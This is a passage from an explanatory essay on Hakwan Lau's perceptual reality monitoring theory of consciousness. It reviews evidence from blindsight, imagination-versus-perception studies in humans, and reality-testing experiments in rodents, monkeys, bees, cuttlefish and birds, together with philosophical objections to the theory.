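- accuracy in both cases: Φ(2 ÷ √2) = 92%, where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a value

She can guess as accurately as before. But if the criterion is still 1, the discriminator marks only 31% of real signals as real, so most of the time she has no experience of seeing anything, which is how PRM explains blindsight.

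| Case | Average and standard deviation of noise | Average and standard deviation of real signals | Criterion | Forced-choice accuracy | Real signals marked real | Noise marked real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy vision | 0 and 1 | 2 and 1 | 1 | 92% | 84% | 16% |
| After damage | 0 and 0.4 | 0.8 and 0.4 | 1 | 92% | 31% | 0.6% |
| After damage, with a new criterion | 0 and 0.4 | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.4 | 92% | 84% | 16% |
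| Noisier vision with the old criterion | 0 and 1.5 | 3 and 1.5 | 1 | 92% | 91% | 25% |

These numbers only illustrate the mechanism. Lau says patients guess correctly about 80% of the time, so real damage probably also makes signals harder to tell from noise.

If the account is right, a patient whose discriminator learned the new level of noise would regain conscious sight without any improvement in her visual signals. Very strong signals should also be conscious even if the criterion never changes. Some patients report seeing movement, but not still objects, in the blind part of the visual field. The account could explain this if movement produces stronger signals, but signals about movement might instead reach the rest of the brain by a different route.

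The same calculations fit a rival explanation. The philosopher Ian Phillips argues that blindsight is degraded conscious vision, in which the patient has faint experiences but is cautious about describing them as seeing. On this view, the criterion applies to her decision about what to say, and the 31% is how often she is willing to say "yes".

Lau's best evidence against this comes from a patient, GY. In one experiment, GY had to name the interval in which a stimulus had *not* appeared. When the stimulus was in his blind field, he did worse than chance, tending to name the interval in which it *had* appeared. If he had been even faintly aware of it, he should have been able to follow the instruction. In another experiment, GY bet on his own answers, and his bets matched his accuracy less closely in the blind field than in the normal one. In their 2022 review of *In Consciousness We Trust*,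 Phillips and Simon Brown argue that weak awareness and cautious responding could explain these results too.

This dispute matters because Lau uses blindsight to criticise most other research on consciousness. Experiments usually compare brain activity for seen and unseen stimuli. But people also do better at tasks involving the stimuli they see, so the difference in activity might reflect how well they perform. Lau wants experimenters to keep performance equal while changing only experience. Phillips and Brown point out that some theorists would call this a mistake, because they think the capacity to perform such tasks is part of what consciousness is. On that view, controlling for performance would be like comparing a famous person with an obscure one while ensuring that equal numbers of people recognise them. Blindsight is Lau's main evidence that performance and experience can vary separately,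 and he loses that evidence if blindsight is really weak conscious vision.

### The edge of the visual field

At the edge of the visual field, people seem to make the opposite mistake. In several studies, participants were overconfident in their judgements about peripheral stimuli, and reported seeing absent stimuli more often there than near the centre of their gaze. Researchers call this subjective inflation. PRM can explain this if peripheral signals are noisier than the discriminator's estimate allows. In the last row of the table, all activity is one and a half times as strong as in healthy vision. Forced-choice accuracy is still 92%, but the discriminator marks 25% of noise as real instead of 16%.

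Winter and Peters tested a version of this idea in 2022. They found that simple errors in how much noise the visual system expects could explain both why people's confidence doesn't match their accuracy across the visual field and how attention changes that mismatch, according to *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty* (Peters and Azimi Asrari, 2025).

Phillips and Brown notice that Lau's discussion of inflation allows two interpretations. On one, people experience little at the edge of vision but misjudge their experience as rich. On the other, weak peripheral signals become conscious, so the experience is rich but unreliable. Only the second explains experience by the discriminator's criterion. It would also help Lau in a wider disagreement about how much people experience. Most people say they see a whole scene in detail, although only a small part of it seems to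 enter a global workspace. They could be right if the discriminator marks much more than the brain broadcasts. But we would expect overconfidence and false reports on either interpretation.

### Experiments on people

Several other findings suggest that the brain doesn't fully adjust for changes in its own noise. The excitability of neurons in the visual areas varies from moment to moment. When it is high just before a trial, people are more likely to report a stimulus that isn't there. They also rate stimuli as more visible and are more confident, even when their judgements are no more accurate. In a 2012 experiment by Rahnev, Lau and others, adding noise to activity in the visual cortex made people less accurate but more confident. A discriminator with a fixed criterion would produce both sets of results, because extra activity of any kind pushes more signals over the criterion.

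PRM also predicts that a real stimulus should disappear from experience if its signal resembles one that the discriminator ought to reject. Researchers have tested this with contact lenses that carry a tiny projector, so that an image moves with the eye and always falls on the same part of the retina. Objects in the world don't normally behave like this, and the image usually fades. A bright yellow disc can also vanish when it stays still in front of a rotating grid of blue crosses. It resembles a blind spot caused by damage to the retina, which stays in place while everything else moves. Both effects suggest that the brain discards signals unlikely to come from outside, but they don't show where this happens. The visual system might do it before any signal reaches a mechanism that controls belief.

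The best experiments on confusing imagination with perception come from the neuroscientist Nadine Dijkstra and her colleagues at University College London. They revived a 1910 study in which Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects there. None of her participants noticed the pictures. Such studies are hard to repeat, because once people know something real might appear, they start looking for it. In *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* (2023), Dijkstra and Fleming solved this by giving each person only one critical trial.

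In their first experiment, 272 people looked at shifting visual noise and imagined a pattern of tilted stripes. On the last trial, without warning, a real pattern faded in until it was barely visible. For some people, its stripes had the same tilt as the imagined ones, and for others they were at right angles to them. Everyone then said how vivid their image had been and whether they thought a real pattern had appeared.

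Dijkstra and Fleming compared three models. If the brain keeps imagination and perception apart, the tilt of the real stripes shouldn't affect people's answers. If the brain discounts whatever a person intends to imagine, as Perky's results suggest, people should be less likely to judge a pattern real when it matches what they are imagining. If the two signals add together, and people judge the total to be real when it is strong enough, they should be *more* likely to judge a matching pattern real. They should also report a more vivid image when they judge it real.

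The results fitted the last model. When the tilts matched, 41% of people judged the pattern real, compared with 25% when they didn't. Among those with matching tilts, people who said the pattern was real gave an average vividness rating of 3.12, and people who said they had imagined it gave 2.16. To rule out the possibility that the first group had rated the real pattern by mistake, the researchers repeated the experiment with 339 people and never showed a pattern. Those who wrongly said that one had appeared still gave higher average ratings than the others, 2.8 against 2.29.

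People seem to judge whether a sight is real partly by its strength, and they can mistake a strong enough mental image for reality. They also seem to have little insight into these mistakes. In *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) found that people's confidence in a similar task didn't reveal which of their judgements came from imagination.

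Brain imaging offers some clues about where the judgement happens. Dijkstra and Fleming reanalysed scans of 35 people and found that activity in three areas, including part of the right prefrontal cortex, increased both with the vividness of mental images and with the visibility of real stimuli. The two patterns were only slightly similar. A program trained on one classified the other correctly 52–53% of the time, when chance was 50%.

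A later study by Dijkstra's group focused on the fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the brain. Dijkstra explains in Live Science's *Strikingly simple 'dial' in the brain may help it distinguish imagination from reality* that this area is active both when people see something and when they imagine it, but to different degrees. Nakamura and Lau (2025), in *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*, interpret the study as showing that higher brain regions monitor signals in the fusiform gyrus to judge whether a stimulus is present. This monitoring is close to what PRM describes, but the study concerns people's judgements about what is real, while PRM is a theory about which states are conscious.

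Other evidence for a role of the prefrontal cortex is suggestive. People with a larger paracingulate sulcus, a fold near the front of the brain, do better on tests of reality monitoring, and the shape of this fold differs between people with schizophrenia who hallucinate and those who don't. But many psychologists use "reality monitoring" for remembering whether one saw something or only imagined it, which might have little to do with what makes a current perception conscious. They call the ability to tell the difference at the time "reality testing", as Samuel Gershman explains in *The Generative Adversarial Brain* (2019). Activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex is more relevant, since it differs depending on whether an item is in view or only in memory.

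### Objections to the theory

Phillips and Brown call PRM a "promising sketch" but list several gaps. Lau doesn't explain in detail how the discriminator computes its output. It's also unclear whether the discriminator marks the activity of single neurons, a group of neurons or the whole visual system. Smell is a problem for the idea of addresses, because the brain areas that process smells lack the orderly spatial layout of the visual areas. Thoughts and emotions are even harder to account for. When someone thinks about calculus, for example, there may be no sensory signal for the discriminator to check.

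Imagination is a problem for PRM even within vision. People consciously experience what they imagine, so marking a signal as a reflection of the world now can't be the only way to make it conscious. Lau proposes that the discriminator can also apply other marks, such as "memory" or "imagination". An imagined dot would then be consciously experienced as imagined, and only noise would be left out. But PRM also relies on the fact that the visual areas can hold items in memory without the person experiencing them. The theory needs to explain why the discriminator sends out a pointer for a conscious mental image but not for an item held in memory, when both come from inside the brain.

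Some of the evidence for PRM supports a close rival at least as well. In Fleming's *Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space* (2019), awareness depends on a one-dimensional higher-order state that runs from "absent" to "present". According to Peters and Azimi Asrari, the higher-order state in Fleming's theory represents only the strength of the sensory signal, while in PRM it also represents whether the signal is real or imagined. Dijkstra and Fleming's participants seemed to rely on signal strength, and their answers can be explained without a separate representation of whether the signal was real.

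The podcaster Ginger Campbell interviewed Lau about his book and was unconvinced. In *Excerpt from BS 196 with Hakwan Lau*, she accepts that reality monitoring matters for telling experience from imagination, but objects that Lau focuses on the cortex and says little about emotion, which some neuroscientists trace to deeper parts of the brain. If they are right and consciousness begins there too, the discriminator might sort experiences that an animal already has.

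### Is it a higher-order theory?

Lau and Michel call PRM a higher-order theory because the discriminator's output is about a sensory state. Lau says the discriminator needs a model of the brain's own sensory activity but not a model of the world. *Learning to be conscious* (2019) adopts Lau's remark that awareness always involves a "(subpersonal) metacognition", meaning metacognition that happens in part of the brain without the person having to do or know anything.

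One could doubt this description, because a brain could keep noise from affecting belief with a simple filter that lets strong signals through and blocks weak ones. A filter doesn't represent the signals it blocks, just as a sieve doesn't represent the stones it holds back. If the discriminator were only a filter, PRM would be a first-order theory, much like Tye's, on which perceptions are conscious when they are strong enough to influence belief.

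Lau says that some philosophers gave up higher-order theories because they thought it implausible that the brain would develop a separate monitor for perception when some feature of the sensory signal itself could do the job. He replies that engineers who wanted computers to generate realistic images found it useful to add a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones, and that evolution might have found a similar solution. This makes a separate monitor more plausible, but it doesn't show that the brain has one or that the monitor's output refers to sensory states. Michel's claim that PRM is higher-order depends heavily on pointers, and he cites early evidence that the prefrontal cortex could use something like them.

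Even with pointers, PRM differs greatly from Rosenthal's theory. Michel says that when the discriminator marks a signal as real, the person represents both that there is a red dot and that she is seeing one. But the output, "101 reflects the world as it is right now", includes neither a self nor the idea of seeing. According to Gottlieb, many higher-order theorists think that a higher-order state must represent its owner as being in a mental state. Someone who holds this view could therefore deny that PRM is a higher-order theory. PRM still counts as one if monitoring the sensory state is enough.

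### What a brain needs

To have conscious states according to PRM, an animal's brain needs:

- sensory states that represent the world or the animal's body;
- a mechanism that sorts these states by whether they reflect the world now, using cues such as strength relative to noise;
- an output from this mechanism that refers to a particular sensory state and marks its status;
- a system that forms beliefs, receives this output and can use it to reach the sensory state.

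Perceptual reality monitoring doesn't need language, a theory of other minds, or a second state that copies the sensory content. The discriminator works automatically, so the animal doesn't have to introspect or have any idea of itself. The brain doesn't have to broadcast the content widely either. Phillips and Brown explain that on Lau's view, marking a state as real makes broadcasting easier but doesn't guarantee it.

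PRM probably doesn't require concepts of mental states either, although Michel's wording leaves some doubt. He says at one point that the discriminator's output should lead a person to believe that she is *seeing* a red dot, which an animal without the concept of seeing couldn't believe. Elsewhere he says only that she becomes disposed to believe that there is a red dot. The weaker version is enough for the discriminator to work, since an animal that believes there is a dot when the dot is real has avoided the original problem.

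PRM's requirement for a belief-forming system could exclude many animals. If an insect's brain separated real signals from noise but used the results only to steer its flight, the insect wouldn't meet the requirement. Tye and Allen-Hermanson already disagree about whether bees have beliefs, and applying PRM to bees raises the same dispute.

Lau is more sceptical about animals in his book than he was in the Brain Inspired interview. In the interview, he said that "very young children and smart animals" presumably have the mechanism, even if they don't know what a self is. Phillips and Brown report that he expresses doubts about many species in the book, and Campbell understood him to restrict consciousness to a limited number of mammals, those whose cortex seems to have the right circuits.

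Phillips and Brown ask how the excluded animals find food and avoid predators when their sensory neurons are presumably as noisy as ours. They may have another way of dealing with noise, and Lau would then have to explain why that mechanism doesn't make their perceptions conscious. He can't answer that it is in the wrong part of the brain, because he holds that only information processing matters for consciousness. He accepts that a fairly simple robot could be conscious if it had the right monitor. To exclude a trout, he would have to show that nothing in its brain does the discriminator's job.

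## Which animals show signs of reality monitoring?

The best evidence of reality monitoring would come from an animal that treats the same sensory content differently depending on whether it was caused by something in the world or by memory, expectation or noise. The difference could appear in the animal's behavior or in how its brain processes the content. This test follows from Michel's point that similar neuronal signals sometimes need to have different effects on belief.

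Sensible behaviour isn't enough to show that an animal monitors reality. A mouse may never mistake a memory of sugar for real sugar simply because remembering sugar involves nothing like the taste of it. Its brain would then have no need to tell the two apart. Mistakes can therefore be more revealing than successes, because an animal can confuse a memory with a perception only if the two are alike. Researchers have looked for such mistakes mainly in rats and mice, and they usually call the ability to avoid them "reality testing".

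### Tasting sugar that isn't there

Many animals avoid a food after it has made them ill. The psychologist Peter Holland used this reaction to study what happens when a rat learns that a tone predicts sugar. The tone might directly trigger a movement towards the food cup, or it might first evoke a representation of the sugar. *Nonconceptual Metacognition* (Greely, 2023) describes his series of experiments, published in 1990.

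Holland taught rats that one tone predicted one flavour of sugar solution and a second tone predicted another. He then made them ill after they drank the second flavour, with no tone playing. When he later played the tones without any sugar, the rats went to the cup much less often for the second tone than for the first. They had never been ill while hearing either tone, so the second tone must have affected them through what they had learned about the flavour.

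The rats' faces and movements suggested that the tone evoked a taste. Rats gape, shake their heads and rub their chins when they taste something nasty. Holland's rats did this when they drank plain sugar solution during the second tone. In another experiment, he paired one tone with sugar and another with salt, then made the rats ill with a mixture of sugar and salt. Playing the tones together now produced signs of disgust, but neither tone did alone. This makes sense if the tones evoked tastes that combined into something like the taste of the mixture.

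Holland also reversed the procedure. He paired a tone with sugar as before, then played the tone without sugar and made the rats ill. Afterwards, they ate less sugar, although sugar had never made them ill. This effect is called representation-mediated taste aversion. In *Imagine that*, Fast, Biedermann and Blaisdell (2016) describe a similar experiment and say the tone evokes an image that can stand in for the real thing when the rat learns something new.

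This effect normally occurs only early in training. According to Greely, it disappeared after as few as 40 pairings of the cue with food, whereas making the food itself unpleasant still changed how rats responded to the cue after 160 pairings. The usual interpretation is that a rat at first mistakes the taste evoked by the cue for real sugar, and so associates the sugar with its illness, but learns to tell the two apart with more training.

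Kim and Koh (2016), in *Impaired Reality Testing in Mice Lacking Phospholipase Cβ1*, found this change in healthy mice between the third and fourth days of training. Their main experiment had four steps:

1. Once a day for three or four days, each mouse smelled one odour, cocoa or cinnamon, just before sugar pellets dropped into a cup. It smelled the other odour without getting any sugar.
2. The experimenters offered the mouse 60 pellets and counted how many it ate in 20 minutes.
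3. The next day, they injected it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, and 90 seconds later presented the odour that had predicted sugar. Control mice smelled the other odour instead.
4. A day later, they counted again how many pellets it ate.

They measured aversion as the proportional drop in the number of pellets eaten, so a mouse that went from 50 pellets to 30 would score 0.4. After three days of training, healthy mice that had been nauseous while smelling the sugar odour showed a clear aversion compared with the controls, but after four days they didn't.

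Kim and Koh ran the same test on mice without the gene for phospholipase C β1, an enzyme involved in signalling between neurons. These mice are useful for studying schizophrenia because they are hyperactive and have poor working memory, among other traits. They learned about the odours as well as healthy mice did, but they formed the aversion after both three and four days. We would expect this if the mice kept confusing the evoked taste with sugar, which would fit with the hallucinations that people with schizophrenia often have.

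After four days of training, the odour still evoked some representation of sugar in the healthy mice, so habit, though a simpler explanation, doesn't account for their response. Kim and Koh made other mice ill with the sugar itself, and these mice then spent less time searching the cup when they smelled the odour, even after four days of training. If the odour had sent them to the cup out of habit, without making them represent sugar, their response wouldn't have changed when the sugar lost its appeal.

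One result fits less well. The mice that learned to avoid sugar through the odour alone still searched the cup for it as much as the controls did. If they had come to find sugar unpleasant, they should have searched less, as the mice made ill by the sugar did. Their aversion may have been too weak to affect the search, but it seems to have differed from an aversion to real sugar.

### Drugs, brain damage and false tastes

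Other experiments support a link with hallucination. *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* (Fry, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) reviews several. In one, Michael McDannald and colleagues taught rats that a light predicted sugar pellets, then made them ill while the light was on. Damage to the lower hippocampus soon after birth is another model of schizophrenia, and rats with this damage later ate fewer pellets than healthy rats. Both groups had learned about the light at the same rate, so faster learning doesn't explain the difference. Mice given ketamine in adolescence also formed stronger aversions of this kind, and the antipsychotic risperidone removed the effect.

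*Signaling-specific inhibition of the CB1 receptor for cannabis use disorder* describes a version of the test for drugs that can cause psychosis. Experimenters give mice an odour and a taste together six times, then present the odour alone and make the mice ill. Untreated mice afterwards avoid only the odour. Mice given THC (the main psychoactive substance in cannabis), amphetamine or the drug MK-801 also avoid the taste, according to the paper.

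The most direct sign of a false taste comes from mice with a mutated *DISC1* gene. Fry and others trained them to expect sugar solution after a tone, then played the tone and gave them plain water. The mice licked for longer than healthy mice, in the pattern mice usually show when drinking something sweet. Activity also increased in the insular cortex, which processes taste. The antipsychotic haloperidol weakened the effect. Greely adds that healthy mice responded similarly after brief training but less so after long training.

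Similarly, if experimenters repeatedly show people a picture together with a faint tone, some later report hearing the tone when only the picture appears. People who already hallucinate are more likely to report this, and brain scans show activity in areas that respond to real sounds. This is some evidence that the rodents' false tastes involve real sensory content. It's weaker evidence that the animals experience these tastes, since mice, unlike people, can't tell experimenters what they perceive.

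### Does the mouse need a monitor?

The results for healthy rodents have at least two explanations. The evoked taste may stay much the same while a monitor learns to discount it, or the taste itself may change. Holland suggested that the cue first evokes a realistic sensory representation and later a less perceptual one. If the later representation contains little or no taste, the mouse can't link illness to a taste and doesn't need to work out where the taste came from.

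Kim and Koh think that the representation changes between the third and fourth days. They propose comparing activity in the taste area of the cortex on each day with the activity that real sugar causes. If the cue activated this area just as strongly on the fourth day but healthy mice no longer formed the aversion, the same content would be having a different effect, as PRM predicts. If the activity had faded, there would be less reason to posit a monitor, although one that relies on signal strength could still be involved.

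Theories of associative learning offer another explanation for the timing. They hold that an animal learns from prediction error, the difference between what happens and what it expected. Fry and colleagues write this as λ − *V*, where λ is the most that the animal can learn about an event and *V* is what it has learned so far. If λ is 1 and each pairing closes a fifth of the remaining gap, the error falls from 1 at the first pairing to about 0.11 after ten. Dopamine neurons respond to such errors. High dopamine early in training might therefore make it easier for the animal to link an evoked taste to illness, and abnormal dopamine might prolong this period in the models of schizophrenia. This explanation does not require the animal to represent where the taste came from.

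Holland tested a related idea, that a cue becomes harder to associate with new things as it becomes more reliable. Presenting the cue without food usually reverses this effect. But when Holland did this, rats with little training still formed stronger aversions than rats with a lot. This counts against that associative explanation, but not against the one based on dopamine.

### Confident false alarms in mice

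In *Striatal dopamine mediates hallucination-like perception in mice*, Schmack, Bosc and colleagues (2021) studied false perceptions without using illness or food memories. Mice and people listened to noise that contained a faint tone on half of the trials. To report whether they had heard the tone, people pressed one of two buttons and mice poked their noses into one of two ports.

Schmack and colleagues also measured confidence. People rated theirs with a slider. Mice had to wait an unpredictable time for a reward after a correct choice, so a mouse that was sure had reason to wait longer before giving up. If a mouse reported a tone when there was none and then waited a long time, the experimenters counted this as a hallucination-like perception. People who made more of these confident mistakes also reported more hallucinations in daily life.

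Mice made confident false reports more often after receiving ketamine and when the experimenters raised their expectation of hearing a tone. Dopamine in the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain, tended to be higher just before these mistakes. Using light to increase dopamine release in the tail of the striatum made the mistakes more common, and haloperidol reversed this effect.

Schmack and colleagues explain the mistakes as inferences that give too much weight to expectation. Suppose a mouse hears a sound that is twice as likely to occur without a tone as with one. If the mouse expects a tone on half of the trials, the probability that there was a tone is one in three:

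- 0.5 × 1 ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2) = 33%

If it expects a tone on 80% of trials, the same sound makes a tone more likely than not:

- 0.8 × 1 ÷ (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 67%

The second mouse should report a tone even though it heard the same sound as the first. Its brain has combined an expectation with a sound and reached the wrong conclusion. It could do this without representing the expectation as internal or the sound as external.

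*Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability* acknowledges that many false alarms aren't true hallucinations, but argues that confident ones are a better match because people with psychosis are usually convinced by what they hear. A mouse that waits a long time expects a reward, but this could be because it seemed to hear a tone or because it is generally optimistic about rewards. Schmack and colleagues found that dopamine in the tail of the striatum resembled expectations about the sound, while dopamine in another part of the striatum followed expectations of reward. The effect of stimulating the tail therefore makes general optimism a less likely explanation for at least some of the false alarms.

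The experiment matters for PRM mainly because it separates a mouse's confidence from its accuracy. A discriminator that marked noise as real would lead to confident false reports, but so would an ordinary perceptual decision based on a misleading expectation. The experiment can't show which of the two caused the reports.

### Seen and remembered motion in monkeys

Recordings from monkeys come closer to the ideal comparison, because experimenters can keep the content the same while changing its source. In *Neuronal population coding of perceived and memorized visual features*, Mendoza-Halliday and Martinez-Trujillo (2017) showed monkeys a moving pattern. The pattern either stayed on the screen or disappeared, and when it disappeared, the monkeys had to remember its direction. In both cases, neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex carried information about the direction.

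Some of these neurons represented the direction about equally well whether the monkey was seeing or remembering it, while others did so mainly or only in one case. A computer program could use the combined activity of all the neurons to work out both the direction and whether it was seen or remembered. Michel also cites a 2022 study by Hisashi Tanigawa and colleagues in which the visual cortex represented seen and remembered items in similar ways, while the rhythms of activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex differed between the two.

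We should expect this result if the prefrontal cortex contains a discriminator. But even if a program can identify the source from the recordings, that doesn't show that the monkey's brain does so too. The neurons that respond only to seen motion might just be receiving input from the eyes, which stops when the pattern disappears. To show that the brain uses the difference, researchers would have to change this activity and see whether the monkey then treated a memory as a perception.

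Monkeys with blindsight provide a different kind of evidence. Rikako Kato and colleagues (2021), in *Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys*, studied macaques with damage to the primary visual cortex on one side. The monkeys moved their eyes around a screen to find a hidden area. When they looked at it, a visual cue appeared that they had learned to connect with reward. They stopped searching if the cue appeared in the intact half of their visual field. If it appeared in the affected half, they still used it to learn where the hidden area was, but kept searching after finding it.

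The monkeys could therefore learn from the cue in the affected half without believing that they had succeeded. A natural explanation on PRM is that the signal reached the systems for learning but the discriminator didn't mark it as real, so the monkeys weren't disposed to believe that the cue was there. The worry about trained reports that arose for Cowey and Stoerig's monkeys also applies less here, because nobody had taught these monkeys to indicate that they saw nothing. But damage to the visual cortex weakens the signal, and a weak signal might be enough for gradual learning but not enough to stop a search. If so, the monkeys would behave the same way without a discriminator.

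### Remembering where a memory came from

Reality monitoring of memories is a form of source memory, which is memory of how one got a piece of information. Jonathon Crystal and colleagues tested source memory in rats in 2013. The rats found chocolate at the end of one arm of a maze, either by running there themselves or by being placed there by an experimenter. The experimenters would later replenish the chocolate only if the rats had run to it. The rats returned to the arm more often when they had run there themselves, even after a week.

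Pauline Billard, Nicola Clayton and Christelle Jozet-Alves reported in 2020 that cuttlefish could remember whether they had seen or smelled an item. Cuttlefish are only distantly related to mammals, so this kind of memory, called source memory, may have evolved more than once.

In both studies, all the information came from the world. Running down an arm differs from being carried there in effort and movement, and seeing a crab involves different senses from smelling one. An animal could store these differences as part of the memory, just as it stores a colour or a place. It would need to do more to remember whether it had perceived something or only imagined it.

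False memories are closer to what PRM is about. In a 2013 experiment by Steve Ramirez, Xu Liu and colleagues, mice explored a box while the researchers labelled the hippocampal neurons that were active. They later reactivated these neurons with light while giving the mice electric shocks in a different box. When the mice returned to the first box, they froze in fear, although they had never been shocked there. As in Holland's experiments, the animals had learned something about an absent thing from its representation. In 2024, Lisa Poncet and colleagues reported that misleading visual information could also distort cuttlefish's memory of where food was, although misleading smells did not.

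These mistakes show that internally generated representations can affect learning much as perceptions do, but not that the animals usually have a way of preventing this. The mice that froze might have had a reality monitor that failed under the artificial stimulation, or they might have had none.

### Knowing when they are unsure

A larger body of research tests whether animals know when they are likely to be wrong. In a speculative extension of PRM, Michel suggests that the brain reuses part of the discriminator to make explicit judgements of confidence. If so, an animal that can judge its confidence probably has something like a discriminator. But the usual tests involve only doubt about what a stimulus is, such as whether a tone is high or low, and not doubt about whether the animal heard the tone or imagined it.

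The dolphin that chose an escape paddle on hard trials could have been responding to a conflict between two answers, as Carruthers argues. Robert Hampton reduced this problem in a 2001 experiment with rhesus monkeys. The monkeys saw a picture, waited, and then chose whether to take a memory test before they saw the test's options. If they declined, they got a less attractive reward. They did better on tests they chose to take than on tests they had to take, so they must have been responding to something about their memory and not to how hard the options looked. They might still have been responding to the strength of the memory, which could affect their choice without their representing it as a memory.

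Work by David Smith, Michael Beran and others suggests that macaques draw on limited mental resources to monitor their own uncertainty. When monkeys had to keep other material in mind, they used an "uncertain" response less often, but they used a "middle" response, for stimuli halfway between two categories, as often as before. If the monkeys had only learned to associate each response with certain stimuli, the extra load should not have reduced their use of either one.

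Capuchin monkeys did much worse. In a 2009 study by Beran and colleagues, the capuchins readily learned to use the "middle" response but hardly ever used the "uncertain" one. In a later study, some used the "uncertain" response more when a guess was very likely to be wrong. So the weak results may reflect how willing capuchins are to take risks, as well as what they can monitor. The results also show that an ability in all monkeys can't reliably be inferred from macaques.

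The evidence from rats is mixed too. Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal reported in 2007 that rats judging the length of a sound declined more tests when the length was close to the boundary between "short" and "long", and were more accurate on tests they chose to take than on those they couldn't avoid. Greely notes that rats often fail tests of this kind, and that researchers disagree about what success means. A rat might have learned that sounds of medium length rarely lead to a reward, and that declining always does.

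Honey bees behave in a similar way. In a 2013 study, Clint Perry and Andrew Barron trained them to choose between two targets, with sugar for a correct choice and bitter quinine for a wrong one. The bees could also leave without choosing. They left more often when the choice was hard, and they chose more accurately when they could leave than when they couldn't. Perry and Barron accepted that simple associations might explain these results, since the bees had tasted quinine more often on hard choices, so the bees weren't necessarily assessing their own perception.

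### Greely's argument

Greely argues, without relying on tests of uncertainty, that any animal that can both perceive and remember or imagine must be able to tell these states apart, or it would soon be in trouble. If a crow remembers a store of food as vividly as if it were there, something has to stop it from trying to eat food that isn't there. Greely combines this argument with evidence that various animals represent absent things. For example, crows can choose a tool for a later step they can't yet see, and jays store food in a cage where they have previously gone without breakfast.

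Greely then argues that reality testing is a kind of metacognition, because the brain has to represent something about the experiences themselves to sort them into perceived and imagined ones. But rats show no sign of having concepts of perception, memory or imagination. Some researchers think that corvids, the family that includes crows and jays, have a concept of seeing, because jays hide food more quietly when another bird can hear but not see them. Greely replies that even if they do, that concept wouldn't be enough to sort their own states into perceptions and memories. He concludes that animals can monitor their own minds without any concepts of mental states.

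If he is right, the argument from concepts, which excludes most animals on Rosenthal's theory, has little force against PRM. Greely hasn't used his view to defend such theories, and in 2020 he published an article called *Higher-order Theories of Consciousness are Empirically False*. He also leaves open whether animals and people apply reality testing to unconscious perceptions, because people sometimes make accurate and confident judgements about things they say they didn't see. PRM can't easily allow reality testing of unconscious perceptions, since it implies that a perception becomes conscious when the discriminator marks it as real and passes it to the belief system.

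A critic could accept that a crow doesn't peck at food it only remembers, but deny that its brain represents anything about its own states. The brain might represent only whether there is food in front of the crow. Greely answers that checking whether food is there counts as reality testing only when the crow has an experience of food, and that the check is then about the experience. This doesn't follow, because an experience can set off a process that is about the world. For example, a person who smells smoke and looks for a fire is thinking about the fire.

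Greely's better argument is that the mistakes people make are orderly. They mistake an imagined song for a real one, especially when the real one would be faint. If reality testing failed because of a simple fault in the brain's wiring, we might expect all sorts of odd results, such as an imagined song making someone bend an arm. Greely thinks that such orderly errors are a sign of misrepresentation, which requires a representation that can be wrong. But the brain might be wrong about whether there is music, rather than about whether it is hearing any.

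Greely also argues that perception and memory don't run along entirely separate channels, because memory and imagination affect action. Remembering where we left a wallet sends us to look for it, and imagining a child in danger can make us rush home. If remembered food had no connection to the systems that control eating, the crow would never try to eat it and would need no monitor. But a brain could keep everything separate only by having a second set of systems for reasoning and action, and there is no evidence of that.

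Research on monkeys also counts against completely separate channels. According to *Neural Substrates of Visual Perception and Working Memory*, some researchers have proposed that even early visual areas hold items in memory, and later areas represent motion during both perception and memory. The taste-aversion experiments are even harder to explain with separate channels, because an evoked taste changed how much real sugar the animals ate. But the channels may be partly separate. Many of the neurons that Mendoza-Halliday and Martinez-Trujillo recorded responded differently to seen and remembered motion, which might be enough to explain their different effects on behaviour. Crows and jays may also remember stored food more as a fact than as something like seeing it again, in which case they would have little chance of confusing memory with perception.

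Greely's own theory is that animals tell perception from imagination by how each changes when they move. For example, an afterimage follows the eyes, while a real object stays where it is. A great many animals must account for their own movements to see a stable world. This gives them a cue that a discriminator could use, but using it to keep vision stable isn't the same as using it to mark a perception as real.

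The table sets the most relevant finding for each group beside its main rival explanation.

| Species group | Best evidence | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rats and mice | With more training, healthy animals stop treating an evoked taste like real sugar; drugs and brain changes linked to psychosis make the confusion stronger or longer | The evoked taste fades, or the signal that drives learning gets weaker |
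| Macaques | Prefrontal activity differs for seen and remembered motion; monkeys with blindsight learn from a cue but keep searching | Partly separate channels for perception and memory; weaker signals after brain damage |
| Capuchins | Some use an "uncertain" response when a guess is very likely to be wrong | They respond to how often guesses go unrewarded |
| Dolphins | One dolphin used an escape paddle when tones were hard to tell apart | It was avoiding a conflict between two responses |
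| Crows and jays | They plan for absent food and tools without seeming to mistake them for present ones | Separate channels, or memories with little sensory content |
| Honey bees | They leave hard choices more often than easy ones | They have learned which stimuli tend to lead to quinine |
| Cuttlefish | They remember whether they saw or smelled an item, and misleading sights can distort their memories | The memory includes which sense was involved, with no monitoring of perception |

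## Could reality monitoring be more widespread than global broadcasting?

Birch challenged the conventional wisdom in the abstract for a talk he gave to Consciousness Club Tokyo in September 2022. He called the distinction between first-order and higher-order theories "no longer particularly useful" and gave one example of how the conventional wisdom might fail. He said it "could be" that perceptual reality monitoring (PRM) is more widespread among animals than global broadcasting.

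Birch claims only that reality monitoring could be more widespread than global broadcasting, not that it is or even that this is likely. The conventional wisdom is about what is likely, so a bare possibility doesn't refute it. His example is a reason to distrust the conventional wisdom only if there is a fair chance that the example is true.

In his later work, Birch doesn't say which mechanism is more widespread. *The Edge of Sentience* (Birch 2024) sorts theories of sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, into five bands according to how many animals they are likely to include. Theories in the narrowest band require brain mechanisms found only in primates. Those in the widest allow any brain mechanism that does the job of the vertebrate midbrain, such as the central complex in insects. Birch puts both PRM and global workspace theory in the middle band, which covers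 theories on which mammals need a neocortex to be sentient but other animals could use a different structure, such as the pallium in birds. He says that Lau and Dehaene both allow for simpler versions of their mechanisms in other species. Campbell, by contrast, understood Lau to restrict consciousness to a limited number of mammals.

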